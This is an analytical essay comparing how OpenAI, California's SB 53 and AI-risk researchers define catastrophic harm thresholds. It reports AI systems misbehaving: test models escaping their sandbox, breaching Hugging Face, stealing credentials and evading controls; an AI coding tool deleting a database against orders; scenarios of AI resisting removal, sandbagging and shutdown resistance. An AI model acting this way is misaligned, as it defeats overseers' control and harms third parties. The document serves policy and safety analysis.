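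In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. This is a serious limitation because the technology's worst effects may be unfamiliar. OpenAI partly addressed it with a second list of "research categories" for abilities that do not yet meet the criteria, including deliberately underperforming in tests and resisting shutdown. It can move them to the main list as the evidence improves.

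OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. Of the two that remain, high covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and critical covers those that could open unprecedented ones, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A critical capability therefore does not necessarily threaten more people than a high one. Models with high capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with critical capability also need them during development. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the critical standard.

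OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

The critical level was first used in practice in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI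 was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating.

### California's 50 people

California set a much lower threshold in *SB 53*, enacted in September 2025. The law covers developers of frontier AI models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

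Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to one of two results:

- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property"

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

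Legislators excluded risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The definition therefore sorts risks by cause as well as size. If a chatbot's wrong advice about medicines killed 60 people, the death toll would exceed the threshold, but the law would probably not cover the case because it involved none of the three kinds of conduct. The law is closer here to the causal classifications of Avin, Liu and their colleagues than to Bostrom's grid.

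The threshold changed during drafting. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described a version with a threshold of more than 100 people, which counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By the committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), the threshold was 50 people and only harm from a single incident counted.

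The first change widened the category and the second narrowed it. Suppose an AI system, acting without human oversight, steals $60,000 from each of 20,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. Under the July wording, the thefts could be added together as one scheme, but under the final wording a prosecutor would have to argue that they were a single incident.

### One company with two thresholds

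OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the new legal requirements. It covers California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both the Californian and European risk categories.

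OpenAI's definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. The wording is close to California's but leaves out serious injuries, so an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission may not matter much, because these figures are part of a wider definition.

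The *Preparedness Framework* remained in force for what OpenAI (2026) called "the most serious risks". The company therefore had two thresholds, thousands of people in the *Preparedness Framework* and 50 in the other document, and it acknowledged that its definitions of catastrophic risk might differ.

The number of deaths in the definition fell by a factor of at least 20, but this had little effect on how OpenAI graded its models. The legal document divides cyber and biological capabilities into three tiers, and its descriptions of the top two largely repeat those of the high and critical levels from 2025. OpenAI apparently chose these levels by judging which abilities were dangerous, without calculating how many deaths each might cause.

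The document also brings back a version of the persuasion category, now called "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. California's definition has no equivalent, so this category presumably comes from the European side. OpenAI called its approach to it exploratory and still preferred monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

Google DeepMind (2025) had already added harmful manipulation to its safety framework the previous September, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. DeepMind described the concern as additional "expected harm at severe scale". Both companies used the word "severe" but disagreed about whether manipulation belonged in the category. Because expected harm depends on probability as well as size, a small chance of a very large harm could count.

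### The thresholds compared

The table compares these definitions with the upper reference point that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave in 2008. The last column divides the money threshold by the number of people:

| Definition | People | Money | People as a share of 10 million | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | All | $1 million |
| OpenAI, 2023 | "Many" dead or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions | No figure | No figure |
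| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About 1 in 10,000 | About $100 million |
| California draft, July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| California law, September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 1 in 200,000 | $20 million |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | 1 in 200,000 | $20 million |

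The calculation for OpenAI's 2025 definition uses 1,000 people and $100 billion. Using 2,000 people and $200 billion would give the same ratio. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

The last column divides the dollar cut-off by the cut-off for people harmed and does not measure the value of a life. California's ratio doubled between July and September because legislators halved the number of people and kept the dollar amount the same. Three of the ratios count injuries as well as deaths, so they are not strictly dollars per death.

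The ratio of the damage threshold to the death threshold affects which one a disaster reaches first. A disaster that does $5 million of damage for every person it kills would reach the 2008 damage threshold of $10 trillion after two million deaths, well before the death threshold of ten million. Under California's law, a disaster with the same proportions would pass the threshold of 50 deaths at about $250 million of damage, before it reached the damage threshold. The law's damage threshold matters mainly for disasters that cause great damage and few casualties, such as a cyberattack on banks.

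Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book gives 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage as an example of a disaster too small to count as a global catastrophe. California's threshold is 200 times lower in people and ten times lower in money. Californian law can therefore class a risk as "catastrophic" when it involves a local disaster of a kind the book expressly excluded.

A low threshold makes sense in a safety law. Bostrom argued that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so people have to learn from smaller disasters of the same kind. If a developer had to assess only risks that could kill ten million people, a state could miss most of the accidents it could learn from.

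The drawback is that SB 53 does not rank catastrophic risks by severity. A risk of 51 serious injuries and a risk of human extinction are both catastrophic under the law, so it omits the distinction Parfit considered most important, between near-extinction and extinction. This matters little for deciding whether a company must assess a risk, but the category would be a poor guide to how much the company should spend on preventing it. The law allows developers to set several tiers of their own but does not require them to.

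### Where the categories came from

The clearest influence is between the companies and the groups that advise them. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), ARC Evals helped Anthropic write its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, published an outline for such policies a few days later. FAS describes OpenAI's 2023 framework as structurally similar to that outline.

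OpenAI's acknowledgements support this account. In 2023 it commended other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. In 2025 it said that Meta's safety framework had helped inform its five criteria, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. In 2026 it wrote that its approach draws on METR's proposal. Because the companies borrowed from one another, similar categories in their policies are not independent evidence of an older common source.

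None of these acknowledgements connects the documents to Bostrom's grids, and neither does METR's role as an adviser on several of them. The only clear trace of the existential-risk literature in OpenAI's definitions is the term "existential risk", which appears in the 2023 definition but not in the 2025 one.

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also convened a working group on frontier AI, which published its final report in June 2025. In SB 53, the legislature credits the group with sound principles for policy. The legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks and loss of control but not existential risk. The committee's July analysis quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, about waiting too long for evidence. By September the bill's supporters included AI safety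 groups and Anthropic. People worried about extreme risks from AI therefore helped to pass the law, but this does not show that its threshold came from a grid.

Ordinary safety engineering is another likely source for OpenAI's 2023 framework. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described the framework as "a matrix approach". But its matrix crosses kinds of risk with levels of capability, whereas the military's MIL-STD-882 crosses severity with probability. "Critical" is also the highest level in OpenAI's framework but only the second highest in the military's, so OpenAI probably didn't copy the standard directly.

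The evidence is stronger for the 2026 document. OpenAI names two general standards for managing AI risks among its influences, ISO 42001 and the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of most of the harms the document covers, applies safety margins, and decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Engineers who use risk matrices work in a similar way, whereas Bostrom's grids have no procedure for accepting a risk.

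A definition that accepts either deaths or money could have come from the study of existential risk or from engineering. Bostrom and Cirkovic used both measures in 2008, and so did the military in its 2000 standard. Both sets of figures work out to $1 million per death, probably by coincidence. On the whole, the companies' procedures draw more on engineering and on one another than on the grids. The companies mainly took a word from the study of existential risk, along with a reason to consider very large disasters.

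### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity abilities escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private evaluation data to a public page. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but did not affect its customers' data or its products. OpenAI's account mentions no deaths or injuries.

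The actual harm from the breach puts it in the local, endurable cell of the 2013 grid, along with a recession in one country. Hugging Face could repair its systems, and most people did not notice the breach. The harm also fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 is less clear. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and the law recognises four kinds:

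| Kind of incident | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Almost certainly not, since there is no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No, for lack of any known injury |
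| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind does not require anyone to be hurt. The models got around OpenAI's controls and communicated through channels it had not approved. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing whether the models could exploit software, so the exception may not apply. But a model can evade a control without deceiving anyone, and people could disagree about whether the breach showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

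LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the OpenAI/Hugging Face breach triggered mandatory disclosure under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, all of which require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The think tank IAPS writes in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell below all three thresholds. It adds that even for a reportable incident, the laws would require little more than a summary, so what the public learned depended on voluntary disclosure.

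The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the breach. In that version, loss of control was reportable if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception of a developer was reportable even if it did not demonstrate greater catastrophic risk. Legislators later limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm, which removed the clause that would have fitted the breach best. They could not have known about the breach when they made the change.

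The breach did little damage, but it alarmed people because it gave them reason to raise their estimates of how likely a larger disaster was, which a scale of realised harm does not measure. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable AI agents could get around technical controls, work together without permission, and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. According to KQED, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

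Neither Bostrom's grid nor a death toll can record that change, because both leave out probability. Astronomers can raise an asteroid's number on the Torino scale when new observations make a collision more likely, although nobody has been hurt. OpenAI's capability levels can also rise without a disaster. Astra received its critical rating for what tests suggested it could do. But these levels measure ability, and the breach was also evidence about what models would do without being told. A useful scale of warning signs would have to record both, along with which safeguards failed and what might have happened if the target had been a hospital.

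Politicians and officials responded to the warning without waiting for a catastrophe. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents (Fortune, 2026). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his allegations that the company misled the public and is a "public nuisance" because its practices could endanger people and critical infrastructure. Because that argument rests on the danger OpenAI allegedly created, it does not require 50 casualties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

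Bonta called the breach one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). If the others did as little damage, a scale based on realised harm would place all 80 near the bottom, whether they were unrelated accidents or signs of the same growing danger.

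## Severity scales in AI risk research, 2022 to 2026

Researchers usually cite their sources more fully than companies and legislators do, so the influence of Bostrom's grids is easier to establish in research. Some researchers reprint his categories or build on his definitions. Those who run surveys or estimate costs have mostly made their own scales, because they need thresholds that people can attach numbers to.

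### The 2013 grid in a textbook

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of the French Center for AI Safety's textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, reuses Bostrom's 2013 grid most directly. It reprints all five scope levels and all three severity levels with his definitions, and credits him.

In the text around the diagram, they use a simpler scale of local, catastrophic and existential risks. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population and is geographically widespread, but humanity can eventually recover. "Affects" can't mean "kills" here, because one of their examples is the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or roughly 3 to 6% of those then alive. Another example is a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, although 10% of the world's population is now about 800 million people, and only India and China have that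 many. The 10% figure is therefore best read as a rough indication.

Beside the grid, Grey and Segerie show a chart from a 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND drew each threat or hazard as an oval and plotted it by the geographic extent of its consequences. The ovals' positions and sizes are only qualitative. An oval can cover a range of outcomes, so it suits a danger like nuclear war better than a single grid cell does.

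Grey and Segerie describe two further categories in optional notes. One is suffering risks, which they treat as a special class of existential risk. The other is "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for a person's purpose in life. People would be safe and comfortable but would lose their sense of purpose because AI did everything better than they could. It is unclear where this outcome falls on Bostrom's severity axis, because whether it is endurable or a drastic loss of quality of life depends on how much a good life needs a purpose.

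After introducing these categories, Grey and Segerie organise most of the chapter by cause: people misusing AI, AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and harm from the way AI fits into society. Readers can use the grid to see how bad an outcome could be and the causes to see where somebody might intervene.

### Ten per cent dead, or 5,000 left alive

The Forecasting Research Institute also used a threshold of 10% in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but counted deaths. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

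The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts for disasters caused by AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
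| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The thresholds make the questions precise, but they do not match Bostrom's categories. Humanity would count as extinct with 4,000 survivors, even if their descendants rebuilt civilisation, while a permanent tyranny over eight billion people would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe. Hadshar points out that Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, so his 10% estimate for AI is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

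In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes extinction and catastrophe as two types of "existential catastrophe". He uses the term much more loosely than Bostrom does. In Bostrom's 2013 grid, a disaster that killed 10% of people and left the rest to recover would be two rows below the existential cell.

The threshold for a catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, is also 80 times the upper reference point in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would clearly qualify. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, and the tournament's definition allows only five years. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list had no such limit and includes both.

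Asking about two levels of severity showed that superforecasters ranked the risks from nuclear weapons and AI differently at each level. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

The forecasts also differ from the 2008 Oxford survey, in which the median estimate for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at about a sixth of the probability of catastrophe, and the AI experts put it at a quarter. Tournament participants therefore seem to have expected more disasters that stop short of killing everyone, though the 2008 survey had different participants.

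The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could not reward accurate forecasts of extinction, because nobody can check them in time. For the long-range questions, they instead rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say, which is weaker evidence of skill than correctly predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those results give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

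The disagreement may depend partly on which outcomes people are asked about. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people concerned about AI remained roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. They were closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within a thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. That question changed both the outcomes and the period, so the comparison does not show which change narrowed the gap.

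### Loss of control, measured in dollars

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, kept the two-dimensional diagram but changed both axes. They wanted a usable definition of "loss of control", which policymakers were already using in different ways. The European Union's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That could include a recent case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude that case.

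Stix and colleagues plot scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people a scenario affects and how badly, so it combines both axes of Bostrom's grids. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and interrupting the process it has already started.

Persistence serves much of the purpose of "terminal" and "crushing", but it concerns stopping a harm, which is different from recovering from it. Stix and colleagues compare stopping a harm to halting a row of falling dominoes partway, which leaves the fallen ones down. If an AI system released a virus that killed 99% of people and died out within a month, the harm's persistence would be low by this definition, yet the survivors might never rebuild civilisation.

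To fill in the diagram, the researchers reviewed 130 works. They looked for scenarios with a detailed account of causes and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, of which 12 had outcomes concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two are engineered pandemics and two disrupt critical infrastructure. The others are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

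They divided the diagram into three degrees:

| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps costly to contain, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | 4 |

The lower boundary of $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They cite Ord and others for the upper boundary, existential catastrophe, and Bostrom and Cirkovic when they describe the cluster of bounded scenarios as global catastrophes. These citations show that they drew on the literature on existential risk, but not that they drew on the grid itself.

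In one bounded scenario from a RAND paper, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

The researchers could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes of the diagram. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and a list ordered by cost would give the same information. The researchers justify this by saying that worse disasters and longer ones both tend to cost more. This is often true, but using one estimate means the diagram can't show a severe harm that is easy to stop or a mild one that is hard to stop.

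Money is also a poor measure of the top category. The scale runs from $1, which scores 0, to $550 trillion, which scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The top figure is about $69,000 per living person, whereas Bostrom and Cirkovic's reference points come to $1 million per death. If losses rise in proportion to deaths, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people would cost about $545 trillion and score 99.97. A war that kills everyone would score 100, only 0.03 points more, although Parfit considered the difference between these two wars the most important.

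The written definition of strict loss of control restores that difference by requiring permanent harm. Stix and colleagues say that they found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature and that their upper boundary is only illustrative.

Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for smaller events, because none of the 12 scenarios cost less than $1.4 billion. But the sample is small, and people who write scenarios as warnings have little reason to describe small accidents. Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be early signs of worse to come. The Hugging Face breach would probably be a deviation if judged only by its known damage.

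They leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. An economic measure would not capture it well in any case, since output could keep growing after people had lost all influence over the economy. They also call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when control was lost.

### A top level that starts at a million deaths

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) needed a severity scale that could cover discrimination and pollution as well as weapons. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

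The experts considered 24 risks, and for severity each person rated only those they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The levels had descriptions for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Below $10,000 | Minor irregularities at most |
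| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

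If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. In a second scenario, with practical and cost-effective precautions, all the estimates fell, but five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

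The top level combines outcomes that Bostrom's grids separate. A pandemic that kills 1.1 million people and one that kills everyone both count as catastrophic. The 21.5% figure therefore does not show how likely the experts thought extinction was, since experts with very different views on that could have given the same answer.

Permanence remains a criterion only in the column for democratic norms, where the step from level 4 to level 5 is partly the step from a takeover to a "lock-in". This resembles the difference between Bostrom's ten-year empire and one that lasts forever. In the column for deaths, additional deaths above one million do not change the level.

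Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at a given level may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A risk could also reach the top level in any of the ten areas, so two experts who gave it the same probability may have imagined quite different disasters.

The financial column has a gap just below the catastrophic level, so a loss of $50 billion has no place on the scale. In a pilot test, the catastrophic level started at $10 billion, but some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion without changing the level below. They justified the new figure partly by pointing to the thresholds that research on global catastrophic risks tends to use, but took the scale from two existing frameworks for harm from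 AI.

They also report an average severity for each risk, and the top five all fall between 3.44 and 3.49. Averaging treats this ordinal scale as evenly spaced, but level 3 stops at 99 casualties and level 4 runs up to a million deaths. An expert certain of a level 3 outcome would produce an average of 3, and so would one who expected level 1 or level 5 with equal probability. Those experts would want very different precautions, so the full distributions are more informative than the averages.

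None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems themselves. AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, so the researchers asked experts to rate it by adapting the column for human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of the main figures, warning that low ratings did not mean the risk was unimportant. This omission matters for suffering risks because many of the minds in those scenarios would be artificial.

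The word "catastrophic" now has several meanings in research on AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths as an example, and describes risks on seven dimensions, none of which is severity. The other thresholds vary widely:

| Source | Threshold for "catastrophic" |
|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | More than 10% of people dead within five years, or about 800 million |
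| Grey and Segerie, 2025 | About 10% of people affected, or about 800 million |
| *Dimensional Characterization*, 2025 | For example, several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm of another kind |

These differences help explain why surveys appear to conflict. AI experts in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of the Delphi study's highest figure. Saeri and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their lower threshold. They also reported means, which a few high answers can pull up, while the tournament's organisers reported medians. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI progressed in that time.

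### Catastrophe without a single event

All of these scales are easiest to apply to events that happen on a particular day. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that an existential catastrophe need not begin with such an event. Researchers usually distinguish existential risks from social ones by their scope and by whether people can recover from them. Kasirzadeh cites Bostrom's 2013 paper for this distinction, which leaves the relationship between the two kinds of risk largely unexplored.

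In the familiar view, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a very capable AI system causes a sudden, enormous event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. Ord, for example, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" view, smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down. AI-generated falsehoods might damage trust in elections, automation might put people out of work, and cyberattacks might make essential services unreliable. People could cope with any one of these, but together they could leave institutions so fragile that one further disruption would spread from system to system and cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

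This accumulative theory resembles Liu and colleagues' account of slow collapses. In both cases, the individual harms are well documented but the final collapse is conjecture. People have often repaired their institutions after wars and depressions, so an accumulative theory has to explain why they would not do so between shocks.

Bostrom's grid can classify an existential catastrophe that builds up gradually from smaller harms. Neither his definition of existential risk nor the grid's top corner requires a sudden event, and the existential risks he called "whimpers" in 2002 were gradual by definition. But the grid doesn't show how the smaller harms combine to produce the catastrophe. Each would go in a lower cell, such as the one for local and endurable harms, so an analyst who used the grid to rank harms one at a time could dismiss every step as minor.

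Definitions based on expected value have a related difficulty. Suppose twenty successive changes each remove 11% of the future's remaining expected value. Less than 10% of the original value is left, since 0.89²⁰ is about 0.097. One version of Greaves's definition requires an existential catastrophe to remove at least 90% of expected value. No single change meets that threshold, and the twenty together meet it only if they are counted as one event.

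The accumulative view still ends with a triggering event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a path that may not need one. They argue that incremental progress in AI could lead to existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society, even if no machine is hostile and no single advance transforms the technology.

In Saeri and colleagues' summary of the mechanism, economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thought and consent, which gives ordinary people some power over them. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. As AI takes over more of what people do, these checks could weaken without anybody abolishing them. A strike, for example, works only if the employer needs the workers. A company or country that held back from adopting AI could lose out to competitors.

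Such a loss of influence might be permanent and kill nobody, and the scales treat it very differently:

| Scale | Gradual, permanent and bloodless disempowerment |
|---|---|
| 2013 grid | Existential, if it drastically reduces humanity's potential |
| Persuasion Tournament | Neither catastrophe nor extinction |
| Stix and colleagues | Outside the taxonomy |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic, if it amounts to authoritarian lock-in or something comparable |

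The loss of human influence fits Bostrom's grid fairly well, but it raises the same difficulty as permanent stagnation, because people without influence might live in comfort. Classifying it also requires judging how much of humanity's potential depends on humans being in charge.

A gradual process also makes it harder to decide when a catastrophe has happened. A society that delegates most decisions to AI may still be able to take them back, and observers may not know when it has lost that ability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, says that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, or if people noticed the trend and reversed it, the same early steps would lead to a recoverable state, so those steps are only weak evidence that a society is heading for the top corner.

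### Separate endpoints

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, proposed treating existential catastrophe as a "family of endpoints" instead of the far end of a scale of damage. They distinguish three:

- Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
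- Permanent human disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and any realistic way of regaining it, even if they are healthy and prosperous.

These can overlap and need not follow one another. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of the world by biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency, which need not share a common scale. A death toll can't measure all three, because survivors might rebuild after a disaster that killed billions, and a population might become permanently powerless without losing anyone.

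Their calculation of total risk shows why disempowerment needs separate treatment. They divide existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't:

Total existential risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if a catastrophe occurs. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and Q is 80%. The chance of reaching an endpoint through a catastrophe is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. If gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 3% chance, the total is 5%, and a survey limited to catastrophes would miss more than half of it. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own.

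They also set a demanding standard for calling a loss permanent. Anyone who predicts a permanent outcome has to explain what would keep preventing recovery, and showing that the damage would be severe is not enough. A century without recovery does not prove that a civilisation will never recover, and a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a loss irreversible.

The proposal is closer to Bostrom's work than the contrast with a "linear scale" suggests. His 2013 paper had already divided the top corner of his grid into four classes of outcome without ranking them, and Sienicki and Sienicki cite his 2002 paper. Their main change is to define the classes by what happens to people, so that an analyst can examine disempowerment without first deciding what technological maturity requires. But their three endpoints cover a narrower range of bad outcomes. They exclude, for example, a future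 in which people survive, keep their technology and stay in charge, but use that technology to create astronomical numbers of suffering minds.
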